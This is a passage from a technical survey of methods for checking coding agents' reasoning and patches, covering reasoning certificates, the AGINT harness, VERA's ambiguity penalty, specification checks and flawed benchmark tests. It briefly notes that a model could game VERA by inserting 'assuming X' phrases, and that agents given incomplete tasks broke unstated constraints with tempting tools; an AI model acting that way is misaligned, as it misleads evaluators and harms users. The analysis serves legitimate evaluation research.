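Opus took about 20 steps per patch when it explored freely, but it judged only two more patches correctly than it did in a single call. It would have done slightly better with just the changed files. The certificate, a form that the verifier fills in before it answers, added 12 more correct verdicts and raised the average to 38 steps. If the two results were independent, a gain of 12 patches in 200 would be about twice its standard error. Sonnet gained 14, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

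The exploring agents had up to 100 steps, in which they could read the tests and run small scripts of their own to see how Python behaves. Ugare and Chandra disabled Git commands so that the agents couldn't look through the project's history.

### The fields of the certificate

The certificate asks whether two patches are "equivalent modulo tests", which means that the same tests pass and the same tests fail with either one. The reference patch passes all the relevant tests, so a patch that is equivalent to it passes them too. The form has these fields:

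1. **Definitions.** These state what equivalence means and which tests count: the ones that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and the ones that passed before and should still pass.
2. **Premises.** The agent writes down which files each patch changes and how, and what the tests check.
3. **Test analysis.** For each test that the fix should turn around, the agent completes the sentence "With Patch 1 applied, test X will pass/fail because…" by tracing what the code does. It does the same for Patch 2 and compares the outcomes. It covers the older tests only if the patches could affect them differently.
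4. **Edge cases.** The agent lists unusual inputs that the existing tests actually use, and what each patch does with them.
5. **Counterexample.** To answer "not equivalent", the agent has to name a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. To answer "equivalent", it has to explain why no such test exists.
6. **Conclusion.** The agent applies the definition to the outcomes and answers yes or no.

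The third field probably matters most, because it is hard to explain why a test passes without finding out what the functions it calls do. This is a guess, because Ugare and Chandra tested only the form as a whole.

They call the method semi-formal reasoning. The headings are fixed, but the agent fills them with ordinary prose, and no program checks what it writes. Their claim that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims" is too strong, since their own list of failures includes both.

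### Two functions called `format`

Their main example comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Sam, in *dateformat.y() doesn't support years < 1000*, reported that Django printed the year 123 as "3" when asked for a two-digit year, where Python's own date formatting gives "23". Two agents proposed different fixes for the method `y()`:

- Patch 1 treats the year as text: `return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`
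- Patch 2 uses arithmetic instead: `return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`

Python's built-in `format` function, given 476 and `"04d"`, pads the number to four digits, "0476", and the last two characters are "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing 476 by 100, which is also 76. The agent without a certificate reasoned this way and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

However, the file that both patches edit defines its own function called `format`, near the end. When Python meets a bare name inside a method, it looks among the method's own variables first, then in the file, and only then among the built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls the file's version. Django's source code shows what happens next:

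1. The function wraps 476 in an object meant for dates and treats `"04d"` as a Django date format.
2. In a Django date format, "0" and "4" are ordinary characters, but "d" stands for the day of the month. (In Python's built-in function, "d" means a decimal integer.)
3. To get the day, the code reads `self.data.day`. Here `self.data` is the number 476, which has no day, so Python raises an error.

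`y()` always passes a plain number, so this would happen with any year. Patch 1 would have broken two-digit years on every site that used them.

The agent with a certificate had to explain why the test for early years would pass or fail with Patch 1. It looked up the definition of `format` at line 340, worked out that the call would fail, and named the test as its counterexample. The current Django code uses the same expression as Patch 2.

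This is the same kind of mistake as the one about `find_backups`, where the model assumed a familiar behaviour because the name was familiar. More access would not have helped the first agent, because the definition was in the file whose changes it was judging.

### Harder pairs of patches

Ugare and Chandra also built a harder set of 170 pairs of patches, each pair containing two agents' patches for the same bug. The set includes pairs that looked alike but had different test results, and pairs in which both patches passed. With the certificate, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 88.8%, and its average number of steps rose from 10 to 28.

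The reported percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 that differ. With the certificate, Opus's mistakes fell from 22 to 7 on the equivalent pairs, but only from 15 to 12 on the pairs that differ. The certificate was thus much better at stopping Opus from seeing differences that weren't there than at helping it find real ones. An evaluator that used it to compare patches with a correct reference would raise fewer false alarms but miss nearly as many errors as before.

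Some of the improvement may come from the agent working longer. Ugare and Chandra did not compare their agent with one that had to take 28 steps without a certificate. The score also counts only the final answer, and they acknowledge that an agent can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Questions about code, and finding bugs

They adapted the certificate to two other tasks. The results were more mixed, and Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing.

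| Task | Model | Free exploration | With certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering 15 questions about code (average score) | Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Finding the faulty lines of 90 bugs (% found) | Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) adapted the 15 questions in *RubberDuckBench* from developers' comments on GitHub. The questions cover what a project's own code does, how a library behaves in a particular place, what value a variable can have, and performance. Each answer starts with full marks and loses points for errors and omissions, with larger deductions for false statements. Writing and refining the marking scheme took about 12 person-hours per question.

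One question was whether it matters if a C++ program looks up a table entry with `at` or with square brackets. If the entry is missing, `at` raises an error and the brackets create a new entry. C++ also forbids the brackets inside a method declared not to change the object, as this one is. Without a certificate, Opus got this right but added that `at` would handle an invalid key properly "if an invalid SliceType is somehow passed". It scored 79%, because no invalid key can occur in this program. With the certificate, it traced the table's contents and the key's possible values to the same fixed list, and scored 100%.

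With so few questions, one answer going from zero to full marks would raise the average by 6.7 points, so Opus's gain of 8.7 is not very secure. Sonnet's tiny gain would become a tiny loss if the correct figure is the 85.3 in the paper's text rather than the 84.2 in its table.

In the bug-finding task, the agent gets a failing test but no error message, and has to identify the lines that need to change. A bug counts as found if the agent's top five guesses cover every part of the developers' fix. The certificate requires the agent to state the behavior the test checks for, trace the code that the test runs, and explain where that code differs from the expected behavior. Each guess has to be based on one of these explanations.

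A bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, made a function call itself until the program crashed. Without a certificate, the agent blamed that function, but with one it traced the crash to an earlier line that had replaced a safe table entry with one that pointed to itself.

Opus found 43 of the 90 bugs with the certificate and 39 without it. On a smaller set of 43 bugs with less code to search, it found 31 with the certificate and 26 without. Sonnet found 27 of the 90 with the certificate and 28 without, and its first guess was right for 16.7% of bugs with the certificate and 20.0% without. For Sonnet, the certificate improved accuracy only in judging patches, although Ugare and Chandra write that it "consistently improves accuracy".

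### Full forms with gaps in the reasoning

On the 200 patches, Opus still made 14 mistakes with the certificate. Ugare and Chandra found three main causes:

- It assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions.
- It guessed from a function's name what an outside library did, because the library's source code wasn't available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would detect it.

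Documentation could often fix the second cause, but these agents had no web search. In the bug-finding task, Opus tended to miss bugs in code that the test never calls directly, such as a class that only holds settings. It also struggled with bugs spread over several files and with specialized mathematics.

A certificate can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One of the 15 questions was whether some code in ClusterFuzz, Google's system for finding bugs automatically, needs to check that a build directory exists. Opus traced five functions, found a real situation in which the directory's name could be empty, and answered confidently that the check was necessary. But later code already handles that situation by looking for a program in the directory and stopping with an error when it finds none. Opus never followed the code that far, and it scored 57%.

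A reader would probably trust that answer more than a bare guess because it comes with correct descriptions of five functions. The form has no field that would reveal a sixth function the agent should have read. It includes a check in which the agent states what evidence would exist if its answer were wrong and searches for it, but the agent also decides when that search is complete.

### AGINT: fixed code decides when the record is sufficient

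*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) moved some of these decisions from the model to an ordinary program, called the harness. In the paper's system, AGINT, the model still chooses what to read and what to claim, but it can only propose entries for the certificate. The harness decides whether to admit them and whether the certificate is complete enough for a verdict.

The certificate consists of slots, and the harness gives each slot a grade.

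| Grade | What the slot contains |
|---|---|
| Open | No entry that counts |
| Filled | The model's text, without a recognized reference |
| Cited | Text with a reference to a file and line that exist |
| Witnessed | Something the harness observed when it ran code itself |

AGINT doesn't run code when judging patches or locating bugs, so "cited" is the highest grade available. The "witnessed" grade appears only in a separate experiment on reproducing suspected bugs.

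If E is the set of entries so far and the harness admits a new entry a, the certificate becomes

E ∪ {a}

The harness never deletes or changes an entry, so a slot's grade can't fall. Without the "witnessed" grade, each slot can rise only twice, from open to filled and from filled to cited, so a certificate with n slots allows at most 2n rises. The model may still never finish, because it can keep adding text that changes no grade, or never propose an acceptable verdict. After 60 turns without a verdict, the run ends and counts as wrong.

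After every move, the model receives the certificate, the grades and a list of what is still missing, so it doesn't have to recover its earlier findings from a long transcript.

To judge a patch, the model fills in slots for each test it examines. It describes how the patched code behaves, citing a file and line, and predicts whether the test will pass. One predicted failure is enough to reject the patch. Before accepting a patch, the model has to confirm that each test exists, re-examine its least certain prediction, and account for any tests it hasn't traced.

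### A refused verdict

He and colleagues describe a case in which the model tries to accept a patch after recording that a test will fail. With the first Django patch, it might go like this:

1. The model writes that the test for early years will crash, and cites line 340 of `dateformat.py`. The line exists, so the harness grades the slot as cited.
2. The model records "fail" as the outcome for that test.
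3. It examines some other tests, records "pass" for each, and proposes to accept the patch.
4. The harness finds the recorded failure, refuses the verdict and tells the model why. The certificate stays as it was.
5. The model can now propose to reject the patch, or investigate further.

A program that checked only whether the form was filled in correctly would have let the verdict through, because "accepted" is a valid answer. The harness also compares the answer with the other entries, and it would block either verdict if a required analysis were missing.

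Suppose, though, that the model mistakes the `format` call in Patch 1 for Python's built-in `format`. It cites the line where `y()` begins, writes that the result will be "76", and records "pass". That line exists too, so the harness marks the slot as cited. If the model repeats the mistake in the remaining slots, the harness will let it accept a patch that crashes on every date.

The main limit of AGINT without code execution is that a citation shows only that the referenced line exists. He and colleagues say it doesn't show that the model's claim follows from the code there. The harness can ensure that the verdict agrees with the certificate, but not that the certificate is true.

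The fixed rules do make verdicts easier to audit. He and colleagues took certificates from several runs, shuffled each certificate's entries 25 times and reapplied the rules, and the decision never changed. Someone else can therefore recheck a verdict later without using a model. In the Django example, though, this would only confirm the wrong verdict.

Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes a similar arrangement for everyday programming. When an agent makes a judgment that no program can check, it writes an evidence file with its reasons and the inputs it relied on. The project's automatic checks fail if the file is missing or the inputs are inaccurate. As in AGINT, the reasons remain unchecked. If someone changed how `find_backups` sorts, any judgment that listed its code as an input would fail the check, and the agent would have to reconsider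 it. Other agents can review old reasons even when nothing has changed.

An evidence requirement can also apply to the agent that wrote the patch. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, which reconstructs the argument for the fix from the agent's record of work. Every step of the argument must be supported by the issue, code from the repository, or an earlier step. RETRACE then checks whether the patch makes the change that the argument supports. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues left the verdict in Dockerless entirely to a model.

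### How well AGINT judges patches

He and colleagues compared three agents with the same tools and 60-turn limit. The plain agent got only the task, the second also had to fill in Ugare and Chandra's certificate as text, and the third was AGINT. All three could read the repository, the patch and the tests, but none saw the reference patch.

They used two sets of patches, each half correct and half incorrect. The 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live are mostly for issues that some agents solved and others didn't. The 200 from DeepSWE (a benchmark, not the DeepSWE Verifier from the previous section) are for larger tasks written in 2026, with a median solution length of 844 lines. The DeepSWE patches come in pairs, one correct and one incorrect, from the same agent on the same task.

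The table shows the F1 for rejection. This combines precision, the share of rejected patches that really were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong patches that the agent rejected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Live: plain | Live: certificate | Live: AGINT | DeepSWE: plain | DeepSWE: certificate | DeepSWE: AGINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.654 | 0.537 | 0.581 | 0.619 |
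| GLM-5 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.543 | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.171 | 0.162 | 0.494 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.467 |

AGINT has the highest F1 score in every row, but F1 can be misleading here. A judge that rejected every patch would be right only half the time, but its precision of 0.5 and recall of 1 would give it an F1 of 0.667, higher than any score in the table.

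The accuracy results are more modest. On SWE-bench-Live, AGINT raised GLM-5's accuracy from 54.7% to 63.0% and MiniMax's from 54.7% to 60.9%. On DeepSWE, both stayed within one percentage point of the 50% that guessing would give. Qwen scored very low without AGINT because it rarely reached a verdict. With AGINT, it was right 42.7% and 31.7% of the time on the two benchmarks, still worse than guessing, because runs without a verdict count as wrong.

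The patch counts below are calculated from F1 and accuracy. On SWE-bench-Live, the plain GLM-5 agent correctly rejected 10 of the 64 wrong patches and wrongly rejected 4 of the 64 correct ones. With the certificate prompt, GLM-5 rejected 11 wrong patches and 7 correct ones. With AGINT, it rejected an average of about 28 wrong patches, nearly three times as many as the plain agent, and about 12 correct ones.

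Opus 4.8 benefited much less. On SWE-bench-Live, AGINT helped it catch about six more wrong patches than the plain agent, but it also misjudged about five more correct ones. It seems to have become stricter without judging better overall, and He and colleagues claim no effect for Opus there. On DeepSWE, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, but AGINT had an extra rule on that set that required re-examining the test most likely to fail because it demands an exact value. He and colleagues based this rule on their knowledge of the benchmark, and they say the result needs confirming on new tasks.

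AGINT ran three times in each setting, but the other two agents ran only once, so we don't know how much their scores would vary between runs. A small difference between the plain agent and the certificate prompt may be due to chance. For Opus on SWE-bench-Live, the gap between 0.598 and 0.583 comes from a single patch.

### Which parts of AGINT help

He and colleagues also tested GLM-5 with parts of AGINT. They first kept the text of Ugare and Chandra's certificate but had the harness store its entries and show the model what was missing. Then they switched to AGINT's own certificate and its rules for refusing a verdict.

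| Version, with GLM-5 | Rejection F1 (SWE-bench-Live) | Bug-finding score (Defects4J) | Wasted lines (Defects4J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate prompt | 0.268 | 0.240 | 71.0 |
| The same certificate, stored by the harness | 0.301 | 0.600 | 19.8 |
| AGINT's certificate and refusal rules | 0.383 | 0.665 | 17.2 |

The bug-finding score is the mean reciprocal rank. A bug scores 1 if the agent's first guess overlaps the developers' fix, 1/2 if the first overlap is in the second guess, and so on, or 0 if no guess overlaps. Wasted lines are the lines a developer would read unnecessarily while going through the top five guesses.

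In bug finding, almost all of the improvement came from storing the certificate's entries. The same certificate text used only as a prompt scored lower than the plain agent, which got 0.323. Storing the entries probably helps because the task needs a long search, and the model can see its earlier findings and what it has yet to do. With the full AGINT, GLM-5's first guess covered the whole fix for 40% of the bugs, compared with 14% for the plain agent. On a second set of bugs, from GitBug-Java, AGINT cut wasted lines from 31.5 to 11.7.

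Ranking again had less room to improve with Opus 4.8. AGINT only tied with the plain agent on GitBug-Java, though it cut the wasted lines to about a quarter on both sets, partly because a rule limits each guess to 40 lines.

AGINT's certificate and refusal rules mattered more than storage for judging patches. But the last version in the table reached only 0.383, while the full system reached 0.543. The full system also removes the raw text of files from the model's view after recording the needed information, and it sets stricter conditions for accepting a patch. These two changes account for more than half of the total gain over the certificate prompt, but He and colleagues didn't test them separately. If the stricter conditions produced most of that improvement, part of AGINT's advantage comes from making acceptance harder. Extra turns don't seem to explain the advantage, because limiting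 AGINT to as many turns as the plain agent used left its score unchanged.

### Why the certificate prompt gained so little

Ugare and Chandra's prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by six points on their 200 patches. In tests by He and colleagues, the prompt mostly made little difference or slightly worsened results. The clearest gain was for Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, from 65.5% to 69.0%.

The reference patch may explain much of the difference. Ugare and Chandra's verifier was given a correct patch and only had to decide whether another patch would produce the same test results. Many of the certificate's fields are built around this comparison. In He and colleagues' tests there was only one patch, so the agent had to work out what correct behaviour was. They presumably had to adapt the certificate, which may have made it less useful. The task is also harder without a reference. Opus 4.5 scored 86%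 in a single call with a reference patch, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 69.5% on SWE-bench-Live without one, even though it could explore the whole repository. The two scores come from different sets of patches, however.

The two papers also measure different things. On the 170 harder pairs, the certificate mostly reduced false alarms. The plain agents in He and colleagues' tests already raised few false alarms, and their main fault was accepting wrong patches. The certificate had helped Opus 4.5 with only 3 of its 15 missed differences, so one might not expect it to raise a score based on rejections.

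Memorization could also matter. SWE-bench Verified consists of old public issues, and a model that has partly memorized a fix may need only a little prompting to use it. He and colleagues chose projects newer than their models to rule this out. Three of their four models were also weaker than Opus, and may have filled in the form without doing the work it required.

Neither paper separates these explanations. The most direct test would be to run the certificate prompt on He and colleagues' patches with and without the reference patch. The same test would also be worth running with newer models. AGINT's small gains with Opus 4.8 suggest that stronger models need less of this structure, but the Claude 5.5 reviewers in the previous section still searched little and missed many errors.

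## Checking reasoning against the task specification

A trace can be right about every function it mentions and still solve the wrong problem. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, give the example of code that generates passwords with a letter always first and a digit always second, although the requirement says they must have no identifiable pattern. A trace could describe this code accurately without contradicting any source file or manual, so a checker needs the requirement to see that the code is wrong.

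The specification is also a less reliable standard than source code. If a trace disagrees with the source about what `find_backups` does, the trace is wrong, but if it disagrees with the specification, the specification may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues studied the requirements for a car's WiFi system, which called for passwords with upper-case letters, lower-case letters, digits and special characters but gave an example that broke this rule. Nobody noticed the mistake for more than a year.

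### Matching requirements to the trace

An evaluator can split the specification into requirements and look for the part of the trace that deals with each one. The backup issue was a request for a list of a project's three latest backups.

| Requirement | Words in the issue | What the trace does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show three backups | "three" | Takes a slice of the list | Met |
| Use one project's backups | "a project's" | Passes the project to the helper | Met |
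| Show the latest ones | "latest" | Relies on the helper to sort by date | Wrong, because it sorts by file name |
| Include or exclude failed backups | None | Decides that no filter is needed | Open |

The matching has to go in both directions. Checking each requirement in the issue against the trace finds requirements missing from the trace. Checking each decision in the trace against the issue finds decisions that nobody asked for, such as the three R settings that DeepSeek-R1 chose for `_inline_r_setup`.

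Zhou and colleagues built a two-stage system for this kind of check, though it compares requirements with finished code rather than with a trace. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the requirements sentence by sentence and keeps only rules that code could violate. It turns words like "strong" or "random" into rules only if something measurable defines them, and it lists contradictory or vague text separately as defects. Repeated runs sometimes produced different rules even at temperature 0, the least random setting, so the researchers merged the results of up to three runs. In the second stage, the model checks each rule against the code, its configuration and its callers.

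The first stage reported 75 defects in 222 items. Without that list, a checker would have had to judge many requirements that don't support a verdict. The second stage produced eight findings of "fail" or "unknown" in WiFi code that had already passed its tests. One of them was a high-priority bug that the developers then fixed. Zhou and colleagues found no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but they didn't measure how many rules or bugs the system missed.

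One example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a vague requirement can lead to an overconfident verdict. A hotspot had to switch off when the system was "not in use", a term the document never defined. The first stage marked this rule as low-confidence. The second stage still reported a high-confidence mismatch, because the code checked only some local signs of inactivity. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the requirement was defective, not the code. A verdict can't be more certain than the reading of the requirement behind it, so the second stage should probably have kept the low confidence.

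Writing down the right requirements is hard even for a model that can prove properties of its code. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models wrote formal specifications for real issues, and a panel of judges audited them. Only 49.2% of the specifications passed the full audit. The most common fault, found in 48.6%, was failing to capture what the issue required. The other four faults each occurred in 3% to 11.2%. A program could check for some of those four, but not for whether a specification matched the issue.

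A checker can also invent requirements. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that more complex prompts lead judges to reject more correct code, and Jin and Chen later found the same. Making the checker quote the words each requirement is based on, as in the second column of the table, should catch some of the invented ones.

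### How VERA penalizes overconfidence

VERA, Li and colleagues' evaluator, produces a score p between 0 and 1 in its first stage. It then calls GPT-4o-mini a second time to estimate two numbers from the task, the trace and the output, without listing requirements.

The first is a, the ambiguity of the task. A task with only one correct answer gets 0, and a task that leaves one or two behaviours open, such as what to return for empty input, gets 0.3 to 0.5. A request like "fix the bug", which any experienced developer would ask about before starting, gets at least 0.9.

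The second is h, how well the trace handles the ambiguity:

| h | What the trace does |
|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Names the ambiguity and explains its choice, or gives conditional conclusions |
| 0.5–0.7 | Mentions an assumption without dealing with it fully |
| 0.2–0.4 | Goes ahead confidently with one interpretation |
| 0.0–0.1 | Presents a disputed choice as the only correct one |

VERA then calculates

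penalty = a × min(2h − 1, 0) if a ≥ 0.4, and 0 otherwise

final score = max(p + penalty, 0)

The term 2h − 1 is zero when h is 0.5 and negative below that. Good handling therefore prevents a penalty but never raises the score. The penalty is also proportional to the ambiguity, so the same overconfidence lowers the score twice as much at a = 0.8 as at a = 0.4.

The penalty jumps at the threshold. With h = 0.2, a task rated 0.39 brings no penalty and a task rated 0.40 brings a penalty of 0.24, although a language model can hardly tell those two levels apart. The penalty is also easy to avoid, because the prompt assigns an h of 0.5 or more to a trace that includes "assuming X" once, even without a justification. A model trained to get high scores from VERA might well learn to add the phrase everywhere.

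### The R settings, worked through

The `_inline_r_setup` trace picked three R settings without mentioning that this was a choice. Its first-stage score was 6 out of 10, and the second stage estimated a = 0.5 and h = 0.2. The formula gives:

p = (6 − 1) / 9 = 0.556

penalty = 0.5 × (2 × 0.2 − 1) = 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3

final score = 0.556 − 0.3 = 0.256

Li and colleagues report a final score of 0.466, which doesn't follow from their formula. The second and latest version of the paper still gives this score. A score of 0.466 would need a penalty of −0.09, which equals 0.3 × (−0.3). Their program may have multiplied the penalty by an extra weight of 0.3 that the paper leaves out, but this is only a guess.

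Both scores are below 0.5, so the trace fails either way. But the difference could change the trace's ranking, and therefore the published AUCROC. For example, a trace that got 4 out of 10 with no penalty has a score of 0.333, so it would rank above this trace at 0.256 but below it at 0.466.

The second stage also can't tell an ambiguous task from a task whose answer is elsewhere in the project. The judge has no project files, so *a* measures only how much the prompt leaves unspecified. An evaluator with access to the repository should check it before calling the task ambiguous.

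### How much the correction adds

The table compares VERA's AUCROC with and without the ambiguity stage. The last column shows the gain as a net number of extra pairs ranked correctly.

| Dataset | Without | With | Gain | Extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | 0.661 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 333 of 11,200 |
| SWEbench-RE | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.011 | 21 of 1,890 |
| ClassEval-RE | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.002 | 7 of 3,024 |
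| DebugBench-RE | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.008 | 127 of 15,147 |

These gains are all smaller than the standard errors of the scores. They are probably also a little overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the 0.4 threshold after trying values from 0 to 1 on these same four datasets.

It makes sense that the gain is largest on CoderEval-RE, where a task description can be as short as the word "Reset", and small on the bug-finding puzzles, which come with full problem statements. The prompt may also limit the gain, because it tells the judge that ambiguity above 0.5 should be common and that most traces will score low on handling. If most traces get a similar penalty, their ranking barely changes, but the number that pass would change a lot. For example, with a = 0.6 and h = 0.3, the penalty is 0.24, and a trace that got 7 out of 10 falls from 0.667 to 0.427.

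### Tests as a specification

Tests are the most precise specification that many projects have, and most of the experiments on judging patches use test results as the correct answers. Ugare and Chandra's equivalence modulo tests relies on nothing else. In symbols, for patches A and B and a set of tests T,

A ≡ B (modulo T) if result(t, A) = result(t, B) for every t in T

Full equivalence would mean the same behaviour on every valid input, and no general method can decide that. For any program P, a function that runs P and then returns 0 behaves the same as one that returns 0 immediately only if P eventually stops, and Turing proved that no program can decide this for every P. Equivalence is also hard to check in practice because, as Ugare and Chandra note, developers often have unwritten assumptions about which inputs are valid, such as that a year is always positive.

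Passing the same tests is a much weaker condition. Suppose somebody fixed Django's two-digit years with `str(self.data.year)[-2:]`, which takes the last two characters of the year. For 1979 and 476 this gives "79" and "76", the same as the correct patch, `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. If the tests use only those two years, the patches are equivalent modulo tests. For the year 5, however, the first patch gives "5" and the second gives "05", so a test for that year would distinguish them.

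Patches are equivalent only with respect to the tests used. Adding tests can separate patches that had counted as equivalent, but it can't make differing patches equivalent. Two patches also count as equivalent if they fail the same tests, even if they fail in completely different ways.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also require more than the issue asked for. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

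| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the issue never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

The total is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are affected. The audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Experts had already reviewed 1,699 problems to select the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

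In one problem, users of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, wanted its diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to add in their fix. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that resolves the issue without defining that function fails before the tests start. In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, with one change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

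Some models pass such tests anyway, apparently because they remember the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and decided to implement it.

These faults affect a verifier's measured score. Suppose that 10% of the patches labelled wrong actually do what their issues ask. A verifier that judged every patch perfectly against its issue would accept them, and each would count as a missed error. With equal numbers of patches labelled correct and wrong, its accuracy would be 95%. Its AUCROC would also be 0.95, because a tenth of the pairs containing one patch with each label would be ties. A verifier could beat this only by predicting faults in the tests, perhaps from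 memory. Small differences between verifiers with scores in the nineties may therefore be weak evidence of which one reads specifications better.

The effect depends on what the verifier receives. Ugare and Chandra's verifier had to predict the results of the new tests and could read them, so it could see an import of `get_annotation` and correctly predict a failure. Its 93% accuracy is a fair measure of how well it predicts test results, but it is less certain how well that figure reflects its ability to recognize good patches.

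Training on these labels is riskier. For Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues kept only the records whose verdicts matched the tests. When a test wrongly rejects a patch, a filter like this discards the records that judged the patch correctly and keeps those that didn't. A verifier trained on enough of these wrong verdicts could learn to reject any patch that doesn't look like the developers' own. OpenAI's audit covered different issues from those in Zeng and colleagues' training data, so it doesn't show how often this happens there.

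Faulty tests may also help explain why most of the SWEbench-RE traces that annotators accepted came with failing code. Some of that code may have met the issue's requirements. The issue and the repository seem a fairer standard for judging reasoning than the tests, which the model that wrote the trace never saw.

### What happens when the task leaves something out

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how much missing information affects agents. They wrote 48 command-line and office tasks in full, then made six versions of each in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. An agent succeeded if it completed the intended task without breaking any of the original constraints, including ones it had not been told about.

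| Version | Completed (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with answers to the agent's questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

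The last row is the most worrying for an evaluator. Agents finished the work as often as they did with the full task, but every finished run broke a constraint. These violations are partly due to the design, because the tasks include tempting tools that the missing constraints would have ruled out. Still, an evaluator with the same incomplete text would see a finished task and no violation.

The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. A missing prohibition is usually less obvious than a missing goal, and when constraints were missing, success rose only from 0 to 3.2%. If the agents that asked would have succeeded at the average rate of 76.5%, they asked in only about 4% of runs (0.032 / 0.765).

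Other benchmarks deliberately create gaps in coding tasks. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a model to rewrite a clear problem without some of its constraints, so that the problem still looks plausible but allows several implementations. These benchmarks test the agent doing the work, but the same tasks could test an evaluator. The evaluator would receive a trace in which the agent fills the gap without saying so, and the researchers would already know what the evaluator should notice.

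### When to answer "cannot be determined"

An evaluator can list the readings of a requirement that fit both the specification and the repository, and check the trace under each. The evaluator can pass a trace that is right under every reading, since the ambiguity does no harm, and reject one that is wrong under every reading. If the trace is right under some readings and wrong under others, the evaluator can report that the specification doesn't settle whether it is right. *LHAW* (2026) makes a similar distinction by running agents on incomplete tasks and classifying each gap as benign, as leading to different results, or as making the agents fail consistently.

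*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes a way to find such gaps. A judge answers a question using only the specification, not the code, cites the supporting text, and marks its answer as "supported" or "uncertain". Comparing the judge's answer with a reference answer gives one of three results: agreement, contradiction or a gap. For the backup issue, the question might be whether the list includes failed backups. The code includes them and the issue doesn't mention them, so the result is a gap.

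The evaluator can't determine whether users want failed backups, but it can determine that the model treated the question as settled even though the issue doesn't address it. The evaluator needs to give separate verdicts, marking the requirement "cannot be determined" and reporting the model's unsupported confidence as a fault. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into three groups that would also suit the second verdict: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap in the task.

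Whether to ask someone depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the trace's reading is the intended one, M the cost of a missed error, F the cost of a false alarm and A the cost of asking. Then the expected costs are:

- pass: (1 − q) × M
- reject: q × F
- ask: A

With made-up values of M = 10, F = 5 and A = 1, asking has the lowest expected loss when q is between 0.2 and 0.9. If a question takes up more of someone's time and A rises to 3, that range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.7. The calculation assumes that the person knows the answer, which isn't always true. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies which questions users can answer as well as which missing information matters most. The calculation also needs a reasonable estimate of q, and an evaluator that shares the assumption in the trace will overestimate q and never ask.

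Counting how often an evaluator abstains isn't enough to tell whether it abstains for good reasons. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker, the model sometimes abstained itself, and validation rules sometimes turned its verdict into an abstention. In the accuracy figures, this looked like a single overcautious judge. The researchers discovered the overturned verdicts only after recording each verdict before and after validation. They found both kinds of abstention with all ten models they compared. A better model might abstain less often itself, but fixing the overturned verdicts requires changing the rules.

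## Checking claims by formal proof or by running code

When AGINT judges a patch without running code, it can check that a cited line exists, but not that the model understood it. An evaluator can use ordinary programs for some of this checking. A solver can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of claims, and a test run can show whether a suspected bug occurs. The strength of the guarantee depends on who supplied the claims and the code.

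### Translating an explanation into logic

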